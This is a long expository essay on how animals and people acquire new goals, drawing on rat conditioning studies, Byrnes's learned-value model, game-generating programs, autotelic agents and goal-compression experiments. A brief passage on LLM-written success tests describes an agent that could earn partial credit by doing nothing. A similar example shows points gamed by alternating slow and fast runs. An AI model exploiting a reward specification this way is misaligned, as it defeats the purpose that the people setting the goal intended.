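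In a related experiment by Robert Rescorla, rats learned that a light came before food, and then that a tone came before the light. Once the food had lost its value, the rats stopped reacting to the light but kept reacting to the tone. Their reaction to the tone apparently no longer depended on the food's value. The light's loss of value is somewhat at odds with Parkinson's experiment, in which the cue nearer the food kept its value. Rigoli concludes that rats treat such a cue partly as a means to food and partly as an end. The two experiments also measured different things, and nobody has yet tested whether rats would work for the more distant tone after the food has lost its value.

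Fear can spread in the same way. Psychologists have called a learned fear an acquired drive, because it can motivate actions that the original danger never did. Rats avoid pressing a lever if doing so turns on a cue that predicts electric shocks. Experimenters can pair a second cue with the first, then show the first without shocks until the rats stop fearing it. The rats still fear the second cue. Animals also prefer options that turn on a signal that no shock is coming, although they may value the signal only for what it predicts.

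These results support the basic claim that learning can turn something neutral into something an animal wants for its own sake. But conditioned reinforcers lose their power if the original reward never returns, as the learning rule predicts. The experiments also used lights and tones, so they don't show that people learn ambitions the same way. Rigoli suggests that a person rewarded with approval for attending services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to their parents might infer that they value respecting tradition, and then pursue that elsewhere. He stresses that this is speculation.

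### When an animal has to taste first

If wants depend on learned value, an animal should sometimes fail to want what its body needs. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine showed that this happens in rats. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets, then made them thirsty and disconnected both devices. A thirsty rat would do best to try the lever, but the rats favoured it only if they had previously drunk the sugar water while thirsty. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) reports the same pattern for changes in hunger, temperature and sexual motivation. The animal has to experience the outcome in its new state before it adjusts how hard it works for that outcome, a process the paper calls incentive learning.

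The review *Animal emotion* describes an earlier experiment by Balleine in which well-fed rats pressed a lever for an unfamiliar food. When they later became hungry, they pressed no more than rats that were still full, unless they had already eaten that food while hungry.

The rule can explain this, because the rats' estimate of the food's value came from meals eaten in one state, and nothing had happened to change it. The rule fits less well with Balleine's observation that rats needed to taste the food in their new state before they changed how often they pressed the lever, but not before they changed how often they opened the flap of the food tray. Rats that had learned while hungry and were now full pressed the lever eagerly but then left the flap shut.

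*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) retells a similar experience that Dickinson had on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and cheerfully set off to buy more watermelon. He felt nothing wrong until he saw the fruit on the stalls, and he gagged when he put it in his mouth.

### Wanting salt for the first time

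Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found a case in which rats needed no taste. They taught 12 rats to expect a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, straight into the mouth, whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound. The rats found the water disgusting. After at least 50 pairings, they turned away when the lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing.

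The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of a severe lack of salt, a state that the rats had supposedly never been in. The next day the salt lever came out again, without any salt water. The rats went straight to it, sniffed it and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although pressing it had never done anything. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. Some days later, when their salt levels had recovered, their interest in the salt lever had partly faded.

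Simple value learning cannot explain this. Every squirt had lowered the lever's learned value, and the rule changes a value only after a new outcome, which the rats had not yet had when the lever reappeared. Counting the lack of salt as part of the situation doesn't help, because in that new situation the lever would have a value of zero, or a negative one carried over from the similar situation the rats knew. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, add that ordinary planning wouldn't help either if it relied on remembered values, because the rats' only memories of intense saltiness were unpleasant.

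One way to extend the model is to let the state of the body change a learned value when that value is used. In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), Zhang and colleagues propose a formula in which a cue's learned value r becomes r + log κ, leaving aside any later rewards. The factor κ is 1 when the body is in its usual state, so a value of −1 stays at −1. If a lack of salt raises κ to 10, the value becomes about +1.3, and the rat approaches. But κ has to rise only for cues that predict salt, because otherwise the sugar lever and the third lever should have become more attractive too. The rat's brain must therefore have stored what the salt lever predicted as well as the lever's learned value. Robinson and Berridge also conclude that the rats used a memory of the taste itself.

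Byrnes's model allows for such a memory. Besides the Thought Assessor for valence, it has others that predict bodily reactions, including the reaction to salt. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, he suggests that the lever produced the same prediction of salt on both days. An innate circuit gives expected salt a positive valence when the body lacks salt, and on the second day this circuit overrode the valence the rats had learned.

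Byrnes thinks Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to taste first because predictions of bodily reactions fade over a few seconds or a few steps, whereas predictions of valence reach much further. The salt came the instant the lever withdrew, but the thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk over and open a flap. This would also explain the rats' behaviour at the flap and Dickinson's walk to the watermelon stalls. Byrnes concedes that salt and sugar water might work differently. The rats in the salt experiment may also have sometimes been slightly short of salt while eating slightly salty feed, in which case ordinary learning could have prepared them. He thinks this is less likely, but worth checking.

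The rats gained a motive in a day, but in a sense they had always had it, because they already had a circuit that responds to a lack of salt. The runner has no such circuit for half-marathons, but she may have one for company. Asterisk reports that Catherine Dulac's laboratory has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive mice to seek contact. If the runner had moved to a new city, the club's chatter, which used to irritate her, might have become attractive within a week.

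### Status and kindness

Social motives are harder for the model to explain because they seem to depend on concepts that no gene could specify. Asterisk gives the example of someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire and feels ashamed. The shame comes partly from the steering subsystem, which contains no concept of a scientist.

Thought Assessors are meant to connect innate reactions to learned thoughts. In one of his best-developed examples, Byrnes proposes that an innate circuit produces laughter when there are mild signs of danger but the person is basically safe, as when someone tickles a baby. A Thought Assessor learns to predict the laughter from the thoughts that come before it. As the child's model of the world grows, these thoughts come to include awkward silences and jokes about the boss, though the circuit has not changed.

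A wish for status could develop in a similar way. Suppose an innate circuit gives the runner a small reward when people look at her warmly. She reaches the top of the hill first, and two club members whom she admires cheer for her. Her Thought Assessors learn which thoughts came before the cheer, and soon just imagining their admiration has a high valence. Kindness would need a different circuit, perhaps one that reacts to another person's distress. Byrnes mentions that the thought of kittens shivering in the rain can bring him to tears. If the distress eases when the kittens are warm, thoughts of helping would gain value just as the shoes did.

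He also tries to explain why such wants often feel nobler than hunger and override it. On his view, a hunger striker's wishes for freedom and for food both come from innate drives. But to make a long-term plan, the striker has to think about themselves, which people strongly associate with how they look to others, and this brings in pride. So social drives have more influence when people make plans and promises, while hunger mostly influences them at mealtimes.

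Songbirds provide the clearest evidence that animals with a fixed innate reward can learn new goals. A young bird memorises the song of an older one and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether a note came out closer to the memorised song or further from it. The bird's genes make matching the song rewarding but don't specify the song, so two birds with the same innate reward can work towards different songs. If people have a similar reward for resembling those they admire, it could motivate them to run in one town and to play chess in another.

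### Wanting what other people want

One critic of the cake story has enjoyed plenty of cake but never thought of ordering food a week ahead. The critic suspects that Byrnes picked up the habit of ordering ahead from other people, along with the belief that food arrives if you order it, rather than working out the plan from a model of the world. It is hard to see how he could have learned this from a reward that came a week later. On this view, most of what looks like long-term planning is a collection of such habits. School leavers compare universities because that is what people do at eighteen, or because they want to be the kind of person who does. The habits look purposeful because those that brought success also brought status, so more people copied them.

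Byrnes answered a similar argument from a reader, who suggested that children might absorb kindness from their culture without any reward, as they absorb its grammar. He replied that people imitate others because they want to. Sometimes they only learn how to get something they already wanted. For example, a child who sees someone take an apple from a cupboard learns where the apples are. At other times admiration creates the want, as when the popular children at school take up skateboarding and a child who admires them wants to try it too. Byrnes also argued that children in every culture see examples of both kindness and cruelty, so something in them must favour one over the other.

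This is a good reply about motives. The runner could have copied her colleagues, who play golf, or her sister, who watches box sets, so copying alone doesn't explain why she copied the club. The reply is weaker against the claim about planning, because a person can choose only between the examples she has seen. The critic also relies on innate social reward, guessing that an animal as clever as a human but less dependent on approval would get very good at meeting its immediate needs and never learn to plan. The two sides therefore agree that approval matters, and disagree mainly about how much people can work out for themselves.

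Rigoli treats copying as a separate learning process, in which a person takes over the incentives that someone else is pursuing. An experiment could help distinguish this from Byrnes's view. If people pick up wants only from those they admire, the copying probably depends on admiration. If they also pick up the wants of people they are indifferent to, just from being around them, wants may be copied more directly, without admiration.

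### The missing list

Learning needs some innate reward to start from. Byrnes points out that a game-playing program whose reward is always zero will make random moves forever. But we can't infer from this which rewards are innate.

Everyone's list of innate motives includes food, water, sex and avoiding pain. Rigoli finds reasonable evidence for two more kinds, since very young children seek closeness and cooperation in every culture studied, and pursue novelty even when it brings no other benefit. Abraham Maslow's list also includes self-esteem, beauty and order, while Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's includes competence and autonomy. Asterisk cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution had put many specialised signals there, but a count of cell types doesn't show what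 those signals reward.

Byrnes says nobody knows which innate circuits ultimately make him want to do a silly dance in front of a full-length mirror, as he sometimes does. He considers it far more urgent to identify the circuits behind status and altruism, partly because designers of brain-like AI would have to choose such rewards themselves.

Because of this gap, the model can be criticised, like shard theory, for being able to explain almost any want after the fact. Its predictions could be tested only if someone listed the innate rewards, and their rough strengths, before looking at what people came to want.

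The learning rule also doesn't specify how value spreads from one thing to another that resembles it. When experimenters diluted the sugar water in Dickinson and Balleine's experiment, thirsty rats worked for it at once, without having tasted it while thirsty. This was probably because weak sugar water tastes like water, which the rats had drunk when thirsty all their lives. The relevant resemblance is harder to identify in the runner's case. A half-marathon has something in common with both Thursdays at the club and coming last at school when she was eleven. Whether the first thought of entering one attracts or repels her depends on which resemblance her Thought Assessors pick up.

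## Where do the ideas for new goals come from?

Something had to produce the thought of a half-marathon before it could attract or repel the runner. Byrnes's model explains in some detail what happens to a thought once she has it, but it explains much less about why she thinks of a half-marathon and someone else thinks of a cycling club. An idea can occur to someone without attracting them, so we can ask where ideas come from before asking what makes them attractive.

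### Building goals from parts

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares goals to sentences, because people build complex goals out of simpler ones. In the paper's example, someone combines "run the marathon" with "avoid injury", so she still goes on practice runs but lengthens them gradually. The goal also combines with what she knows, so if she learns that stretching prevents injuries, she will start to stretch.

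Combining two goals is different from combining the behaviour that each would produce. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that sometimes wants a big cheese and a small blue one, and sometimes the big cheese and a small pink one. It knows the best path in each case. If it now wants all three and averages the two paths, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones, so it has to combine the goals before it plans. Similarly, averaging marathon training with a rest on the sofa gives the runner half as much training and no stretching. If one subagent wanted the marathon, another wanted healthy knees, and each voted only for its own favourite action, they could easily miss the gradual plan. To find it, some part of her has to plan for both goals at once.

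Adding a goal can also backfire. Suppose the runner tries to stay motivated by giving herself a point for every minute she takes off the previous day's time. Over four days she runs the same route in 60, 55, 60 and 55 minutes. She earns ten points, although she is only five minutes faster than when she started, and she could keep earning points forever by alternating slow and fast days. If she also loses a point for every minute she slows down, her total is always her first time minus her last, which here is five. Abel and Ho cite a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues that extra rewards must take this kind of form, or they may change which behaviour is best.

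The language in which someone represents goals also limits which goals she can have. Suppose the runner wants to take the same route on Tuesday and Thursday, and doesn't care whether it is the hill or the river. Hill–hill and river–river must then both score higher than hill–river and river–hill. But the two matching weeks together contain the same four runs as the two mixed weeks. If the reward for each run depends only on the day and the route, the two pairs of weeks have the same total, so the matching weeks can't both score higher. To have this goal, she needs a way to represent on Thursday which route she took on Tuesday. Abel and Ho describe an earlier proof that some goals can't be expressed by rewards that depend only on the current situation.

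### Games as programs

*Goals as reward-producing programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) provides a richer language for describing goals. The researchers showed participants a simulation of a child's bedroom full of blocks, balls and furniture, and asked each person to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. Participants could explore the room first and try out their game afterwards. The researchers translated each of the 98 games in the final dataset by hand into a short program that takes a record of someone's play and returns a score.

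In one of the games, the player bounces a ball off a wall and catches it. The scoring rule is roughly this:

Score one point each time that

1. the player is holding a ball;
2. the ball then moves with nobody holding it, and touches a wall on the way;
3. the player then holds or touches the ball again.

If we replace the third step with "the ball comes to rest in the bin", we get a new game made mostly of old parts. The participants' games also shared many parts. Davidson and colleagues counted 126 structures in the programs, and the five most common made up 47.5 per cent of all uses. Half of the 126 appeared only once. People also used common sense about objects. Nobody tried to stack balls, for example, though a few people threw blocks.

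The researchers then built a generator that makes up new games. One part of it scores how human-like a game is by adding up weighted features, such as whether the game uses everything it defines and whether any participant ever did what it requires. To set the weights, they made 1,024 damaged copies of each human-made game by replacing a random piece with a randomly generated one, and trained the scorer to rank the originals above the copies.

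The other part searches for games that score well. It keeps a grid of 2,000 boxes, each for a different mix of ingredients, such as two throwing tasks and one stacking task. At each step it picks a game from the grid and changes it, for example by swapping a piece with another game. The new game goes into the box that matches its ingredients if that box is empty or holds a game with a lower score. This stops the search from filling the whole grid with versions of one good game.

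The search started from random programs, without any of the human games, and tried about 6.1 million candidates (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024, a preprint of the same study). It filled every box, while the human games occupied only 47. When the researchers drew the same number of programs at random from the language, they filled 251 boxes, and only 11 of the programs passed a basic check for coherence. A language for goals is therefore of little use without a good way to search it.

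A separate group of 100 people rated descriptions of the games on a five-point scale, without knowing where each game came from. "Matched" games came from the same boxes as human games, and "unmatched" games came from boxes with no human game.

| Average rating | People's games | Matched games | Unmatched games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
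| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

None of the differences between people's games and the matched games was statistically significant. The matched games weren't just copies, since fewer than a quarter of the pairs shared more than half of the recorded play that counted towards either game. The generator did worse on games further from the human examples. For example, one unmatched game awards 40 points for each dodgeball in a bin, multiplied by the number of credit cards or CDs in the same bin.

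This comparison somewhat favours the generator. The raters agreed only slightly more than chance would predict about which games seemed human. A language model wrote all the descriptions they read, including those of the human games, and this may have hidden some differences. The researchers also left out the ten lowest-scoring unmatched games.

Even so, the generator is a good mechanistic model of how someone might think of a goal. One part swaps pieces, another adds up features, and neither can acquire a goal. But the generator learned what a good game looks like from people, so it doesn't explain where people's own standards come from. It also had nothing like a wish to play, and it did nothing more with the games after filling 2,000 boxes with them.

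### Programs that choose what to practise

Autotelic agents are programs that set their own goals and pursue them. The name comes from the Greek for "self" and "goal". The usual starting point for reading about them is a 2022 survey by Cédric Colas and colleagues. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) defines them as agents that learn to represent, generate, select and achieve their own goals, and calls building them a major open challenge.

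A typical agent of this kind draws a goal from a set of possible goals, tries to achieve it, and checks whether it succeeded. It then adjusts how it pursues that goal. To choose the next goal, it can measure its learning progress on each one, which is the difference between its recent and earlier success rates.

For example, suppose an agent's success rate at stacking two blocks has stayed at 95 per cent, while its success rate has risen from 30 to 60 per cent for three blocks and from 5 to 15 per cent for four. It has never managed to juggle. Its progress on the four goals is therefore 0, 30, 10 and 0 percentage points. If it chooses goals at random a tenth of the time and in proportion to progress otherwise, it will practise three blocks 70 per cent of the time, four blocks 25 per cent, and the other two goals 2.5 per cent each. Once it has mastered three blocks, its progress there stops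 and it moves on to four. It spends little time on goals that are already easy or still impossible, and nobody has to plan the order in which it practises them.

People may do something similar. Alexandr Ten and colleagues reported in 2021 that people monitor their own learning progress as they explore. The runner's times probably fell quickly in her first year, which would have favoured running over, say, the piano, which she had played at the same level since she was twelve. But if her interest depends on learning progress, she should lose it when her times level off, and plenty of people go on racing for decades after their fastest race. Perhaps they find new things to improve at, such as hillier courses. The agent in the example could only choose from a list of four goals and could not add new ones.

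Some newer systems can extend their options. In *HERAKLES* (2025), once an agent has mastered a goal, a lower level of the program learns to carry it out, so the agent can use it as a single step towards harder goals. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an assistant built on a language model that sets its own practice tasks. It rates each candidate task by a weighted sum of four scores, which depend partly on how many skills it already has in that area and how often it has used the skill in question. Each list of tasks must cover at least four areas, which stops the assistant from practising the same thing repeatedly.

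Language models can also write tests for whether an agent has achieved a goal. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) uses them to turn an instruction, such as potting the 9-ball without touching a cushion, into a program that gives partial credit based on the share of its conditions that are true. If the only conditions are potting the ball and avoiding the cushions, a player who leaves the 9-ball where it is gets half the credit. An agent could therefore learn to do nothing even when its goal is clearly stated in words.

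### Thirty hours on an island

The richest example so far is from *Is this machine playing?* by Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026). They put 13 copies of Eko, an agent running on the language model Claude Opus 4.7, each on its own copy of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. A file described Eko as curious and easily bored, but nobody gave it a task. Each copy had thirty hours. The island was reset every hour, and Eko kept only its notes and programs.

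The agents set themselves many goals. One put a cube on each of the island's eleven mesas in a single session and called this the "Grand Slam". Another arranged eight cubes in a circle and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground. A third checked its record of fifty juggling catches, found that they had happened too fast for the cube to have left its hands, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. The twelfth agent drew a different figure with the cubes in each of 25 consecutive sessions by reading its list of past figures and thinking of one that wasn't on it.

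The agents also learned from what they did. Cloos and colleagues later gave them set tasks and compared them with 13 agents that had never been on the island. The experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point in an hour, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the newcomers. The two groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower, partly because some experienced agents had written down false beliefs. One had noted that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. It built taller towers after the researchers deleted this note.

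Cloos and colleagues argue that the agents weren't just replaying examples from their training, because the island was new and the agents learned things there that helped them later. This argument is convincing for the agents' techniques but less so for their goals. Six agents discovered that a block goes much higher if they throw it in mid-jump, which even the island's designers hadn't known. But the agents also played basketball and bowling and laid out Orion in cubes, and they presumably got those ideas from what people have written.

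*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) similarly argues that when a system writes its own tasks, its design or instructions always constrain the goals it sets, however open-ended it looks. Eko's instructions to be curious, for example, resemble an innate reward for novelty because they favour trying new things without specifying which.

Eko generates goals, but it does little to explain how a machine could do so. Cloos and colleagues say they have not identified the mechanisms inside the model that produce this behaviour. We can follow every step of Davidson and colleagues' generator, but Eko's goals come from a very large network that may or may not work the way a person does.

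### Goals that cost something

People also set goals that seem to have no point. Davidson and colleagues mention Gareth Wild, who decided to park in every space of one supermarket car park. This goal is easy to write as a program, which only has to count the spaces he has used, but it is much harder to see which of his older goals it served.

Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz reported in 2023 that four- and five-year-olds used more effort than necessary when they fetched or searched for things in play, although they acted efficiently when the task wasn't a game. The children therefore knew how to save effort and chose not to. The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that something is a game because players accept obstacles they could avoid, in order to do the activity that the obstacles make possible. For example, a half-marathon runner covers 13 miles on foot, often to finish near where she started,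 and the rules forbid her to use a vehicle.

The extra effort rules out some explanations. If children adopted goals only as means to things they already wanted, they should have taken the easier route in play too. They may have already wanted fun, but that desire, like the runner's need to feel competent, doesn't explain why they chose one pursuit over another.

Arbitrary goals may be useful because they give people problems to solve. A child who has to cross the room without touching the carpet will learn about the furniture and about planning. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, argue that curiosity suits people because they keep encountering things they have never seen. If play evolved because it teaches general skills, evolution need not have favoured any particular game. The choice of game could depend on whatever ideas a child happened to combine that day.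 This does not explain how such a goal can matter to the child a moment later.

### Do people have a fixed language too?

Each of these systems has limits that its designers set. The agent in the stacking example has a list of goals, and Davidson and colleagues' generator has a language with words for balls, shelves and throwing. However long it ran, the generator could not produce a game about something its language can't describe, such as jealousy.

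A fixed language can still express a huge number of goals. With 20 actions, 30 objects and 10 conditions such as "before lunch", someone could form 6,000 simple goals and about 18 million pairs of them. Most would be useless, like most of the random games. So even if people have a fixed language, they will never run out of goals, and explaining how they find the few worth considering is more important.

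The participants did go beyond the language that the researchers started with. Davidson and colleagues began with an existing language for planning problems and had to add to it when people's games included things it couldn't express. They also left out two games as too complex. They say it isn't obvious how to write a goal like doing well in school as a program, and the same is true of the runner's goal of being a good daughter. People may still have a fixed language of their own, even if it isn't the one the researchers started with.

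The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people learn a concept by guessing what it means and testing the guess, and that they can only form the guess from concepts they already have. Every new concept would then be a combination of old ones, and the basic ones would have to be innate. The argument assumes that people learn concepts by testing definitions. If Byrnes is right that the cortex starts out nearly blank and picks up patterns from the senses, then people learn much of their basic vocabulary too, and can extend it in a way that the generator cannot.

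Learning would make a big difference even if Fodor were right. A runner who runs the second half of a race faster than the first has run a negative split. Suppose a beginner has a stock of 50 simple ideas and would have to combine six of them to think of running a negative split in October. There are 50⁶, or about 15.6 billion, sequences of six, so she is unlikely to hit on the right one. Once someone at her club teaches her the term, she has 51 ideas and only has to combine "negative split" with "October", which is one of just 2,601 sequences of two. She could have formed the goal before she learned the term, but now she might think of it.

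## How can a goal adopted a moment ago already motivate?

Suppose the beginner hears about negative splits on Tuesday and tries to run one on Thursday. Near the end she looks at her watch, sees that her second half is faster than her first, and is delighted. On Monday the same numbers would have meant nothing to her. The learning rule in the account of innate rewards raises the value of a situation only after something good has followed it. Byrnes's cake eater, for example, had to take a bite first. A faster second half has never brought the runner anything good, so the rule doesn't explain her delight.

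Psychologists can produce the same effect with much duller goals. If they ask someone to collect purple pictures, that person welcomes the next one, although purple pictures have never come with food, money or praise.

### Pictures that work like points

McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2022), in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, scanned people's brains while they learned by trial and error which choices were best. The feedback was either points or an abstract, computer-generated image that people had seen only once before, when they learned that it was now the goal. People learned from the images, though less well than from points, and both kinds of feedback produced reward-like signals in brain circuits that use dopamine. The signals were more reliable when the prefrontal cortex, which helps people keep instructions in mind, had responded strongly as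 they took in the goal. In one part of the striatum, the signal after goal images was not statistically significant, but a whole-brain comparison found no difference between images and points.

In *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems for goal achievement* (2023), Molinaro and Collins studied why people learn less from abstract goal images than from points. Students had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures, which showed things such as vegetables or famous monuments. In some blocks, the right key produced "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In others, each trial began with two abstract images labelled "Goal" and "Nongoal", and the right key brought back the goal image without its label. Students also pressed a separate key to "collect" each success, which showed whether they had recognised it.

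In the first version, the goal image changed on every trial. The 90 students whose data were analysed chose the right key 80 per cent of the time with points and 67 per cent with goal images. Guessing would give 33 per cent. (These figures come from the 2025 preprint of a later paper by the same researchers.) Forgetting the goal explains little of the gap between points and goal images, because 95 per cent of the students' collecting responses were correct even with goal images.

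In the second version, another 93 students had the same goal image throughout. They scored 77 per cent with the image and 80 per cent with points, and the difference had almost disappeared by the end of each block. Before the instructions they liked the two images about equally, but by the end they rated the goal image 0.65 higher on a five-point scale.

The goal image might only have shown students that they had pressed the right key. They received course credit for taking part, but many presumably wanted to do well anyway, and knowing when they were correct would help them. In that case, the image motivated them because it served an older motive. The liking ratings and brain signals suggest that the image also became somewhat attractive, but the experiments can't completely separate the two effects. The simple learning rule doesn't explain even the indirect effect, because the image had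 it after one instruction.

### From a full description to a short test

A reward function gives each outcome a number, such as 1 for a success and 0 for anything else. The learning rule can then use that number as usual. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2026) proposes that people build a reward function for a new goal in three stages.

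1. Working memory, the small store that people use to keep information in mind for a few seconds, holds a full description of success. The person compares each outcome with it, and a match counts as a reward. This works at once for almost any goal, but it uses memory that the person also needs for learning what to do.
2. If the person pursues similar goals repeatedly, they find something that the successes have in common, such as being purple. They can then replace the full description with a short test: is it purple?
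3. The short test moves into long-term memory and becomes automatic. Working memory is then free again, so the person learns faster and with less effort.

This meets the requirement that no part already has the ability to acquire goals. One part stores a picture, another compares it with what is on the screen, and a third updates the value of a key. But the model doesn't explain why a match should be rewarding, which Molinaro and Collins list as an open question in their earlier review. Perhaps matching the current goal is innately rewarding, whatever the goal is, as matching a memorised song seems to be for songbirds. An instruction would then only have to supply the goal.

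The first test of the model varied the number of goal images in a block. Each trial involved only one of them, which had just appeared on the screen, so students could have ignored the others. But their accuracy fell as the number of goal images rose from one to four. This suggests that they were trying to keep track of the whole set, although they may just have confused the images with one another.

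The second experiment kept the number of goals the same. Students saw eight figures that differed in shape, colour and whether they were solid or hollow, and four of the eight were goals. In the easy blocks, one feature was enough to identify a goal. For example, every solid figure might be one. In a hard block, the goals might be

- a solid orange diamond
- a solid green circle
- a hollow green diamond
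- a hollow orange circle.

Here, even two features are not enough to identify a goal, because a solid orange diamond is a goal but a solid orange circle isn't. In the second block of each kind, students chose the right key 71 per cent of the time when one feature was enough and 61 per cent when they needed all three. They also recognised the goals less reliably in the hard blocks, but the difference in learning remained when Molinaro and Collins accounted for those mistakes.

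In the hard set, a figure is a goal if it has exactly one or all three of the features "solid", "orange" and "diamond". This rule is fairly short, but much harder to spot than "solid". How far someone can compress a goal therefore depends on which descriptions come easily to them, just as the language in which people represent goals affects which goals they think of.

Two further experiments, each with 51 students, tested simpler explanations. In one, some goal images came back on 75 per cent of trials, others on 50 or 25 per cent, and the remaining trials used new images. If repetition alone made a goal image more rewarding, students should have learned best with the most frequent ones. Their accuracy showed no such trend, at 66, 61 and 64 per cent respectively, though a small effect could have gone undetected. In the other experiment, some images were the goal on half of their trials and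 the nongoal on the other half. Accuracy was 55 per cent with these images and 62 per cent with images whose labels never changed. The screen showed the correct label every time, so an instruction evidently doesn't erase an image's earlier meaning.

The evidence that compression frees working memory is less direct. Students who collected successes faster in one kind of block than in another also tended to learn better in the faster kind. In a model of their choices, slower collecting went with a lower learning rate. Three successes would raise the value of the right key from 0 to 0.875 at a learning rate of 0.5, but only to about 0.58 at a rate of 0.25. But Molinaro and Collins point out that better learning could instead cause faster collecting, because students who have learned the right keys expect a success and so can collect it sooner.

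The 2023 experiments also suggest working memory isn't the whole explanation. Students with better scores on a separate memory test learned faster overall, but their scores didn't predict how much slower they learned from goal images than from points. Students also said getting a goal image felt slightly less rewarding than getting a point, even when the image never changed. They may therefore learn more slowly from goal images partly because they find them less rewarding.

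### The first race and the fiftieth

If the model applies to running, the runner's first half-marathon should take a lot of thought. She wants to complete the course, start slowly, protect her calf and, if possible, finish in under two and a quarter hours. Reaching a kilometre marker can please her straight away, but only once she has compared it with these goals. Making that comparison leaves her less attention for learning how hard she can run up a hill.

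By her fiftieth race, she may only need to check whether she is on course for 1:50. She feels pleased or disappointed as soon as she glances at the clock, which leaves her free to think about the hill.

Fifty races won't give her this test if what counts as success keeps changing. Suppose she races for a fast time in spring, to beat a rival in autumn, and to keep a slower friend company at Christmas. A time of 1:58 is then a failure in April and irrelevant in October, and in December it may mean she left her friend behind. Like the students whose images kept changing labels, she should find it harder to learn from her results.

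A short test can also leave out something that mattered. Molinaro and Collins compare this to what philosophers call value capture, in which people drift towards a simple measure at the expense of the richer values it stood for. The runner may have started racing for the company and the countryside as well as the time. If she now tests only for a fast time, she might turn down a muddy race she would once have loved. Compression would then have changed what she wants, as well as making it easier to pursue. The experiments don't show this, and Molinaro and Collins suggest studying whether compression leads people to misjudge new outcomes.

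### Choosing a goal and pursuing it

A goal also affects people before they reach it. In *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014) argue that the brain values things differently depending on whether a person is choosing a goal or already pursuing one. People weigh pros and cons carefully when choosing a goal, but once they are pursuing it, they mainly value progress towards it. Each sign of progress releases some dopamine and reinforces whatever the person has just done.

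Suppose that at six on Sunday the runner gives a long run a benefit of 10 and a cost of 8, and a lie-in a benefit of 4 and no cost. The run comes to 2 and the lie-in to 4, so she stays in bed. But if a friend gets her out of the door, and being engaged in the run reduces the weight of its cost to a quarter, the run comes to 10 − 2, or 8. She then carries on, although the benefits and unweighted costs of both options are the same as before.

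According to O'Reilly and colleagues, this explains why exercise machines have progress meters and why so many people play solitaire on planes. Steady progress is rewarding whatever it leads to, so nobody needs to value sorted cards beforehand. This could also explain why someone with depression may enjoy an activity once they are absorbed in it, but feel overwhelmed again when they have to choose the next one.

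The theory includes some limits on engagement. A lack of progress is unpleasant and eventually makes people reconsider, though they usually change their plan before they give up the goal. People also remember the effort afterwards, even if they hardly noticed it at the time, so someone who became absorbed in writing one paper may still put off the next.

O'Reilly and colleagues begin with everyday observations, including a father who can't stop organising his children's Lego, and use a computer model to show that the main principles can work together. Experiments reviewed by Molinaro and Collins provide some independent support. In one set of studies, people chose between two equally distant targets on a grid and planned a route. An apparently random disruption then moved them closer to the other target. Switching would have been faster, but they typically stuck to their first choice. This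 fits the idea that a chosen goal gains weight, although people may also have wanted to avoid making a new plan.

The theory explains why a new goal can motivate someone within minutes, but not how a half-marathon in October could motivate the runner directly. O'Reilly and colleagues think an active goal usually has a horizon of hours, or perhaps a few days, and that more distant goals have to work through nearer ones. On this view, the half-marathon motivates her by giving her a reason to do Sunday's long run. She has to choose that run again each week, and each time she gives full weight to its drawbacks.

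### What makes one goal worth choosing?

Molinaro and Collins propose that people choose goals as they choose actions, by expected value, which can come from several sources. In their example, someone might decide to become a doctor because they expect a good salary, have a parent who is a doctor, or find that they are getting better at understanding the human body. They might also entertain the idea "just because".

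People can rely on others' choices instead of estimating a goal's value themselves. In experiments, putting children in a group with the same colour of T-shirt is often enough to make them adopt the group's goals. This is some evidence that people don't copy only those they admire, since a shared T-shirt gives little reason for admiration, though it may still produce a wish to belong.

The loop between goals and rewards mentioned earlier is also a problem for this proposal. The review defines a reward as "a signal that measures the agent's performance with respect to its current goal", so before the runner has chosen a goal, it isn't clear which goal she should use to measure her expected rewards.

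She could judge each possible goal by its own standard. Suppose she has a 30 per cent chance of running a half-marathon in under 1:50, a 95 per cent chance of finishing one, and a 100 per cent chance of still owning a pair of shoes on Monday. If success at any goal counts as 1, she should choose owning shoes, because it has the highest expected score. Judging goals by learning progress would avoid this, because she can't get better at owning shoes, but it assumes she already has the goal of getting better at things.

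Alternatively, she could judge the half-marathon by how well it serves another goal, such as earning the club's respect. But something must have made her choose that goal too. If it was a third goal, the same question arises, and the explanation never ends.

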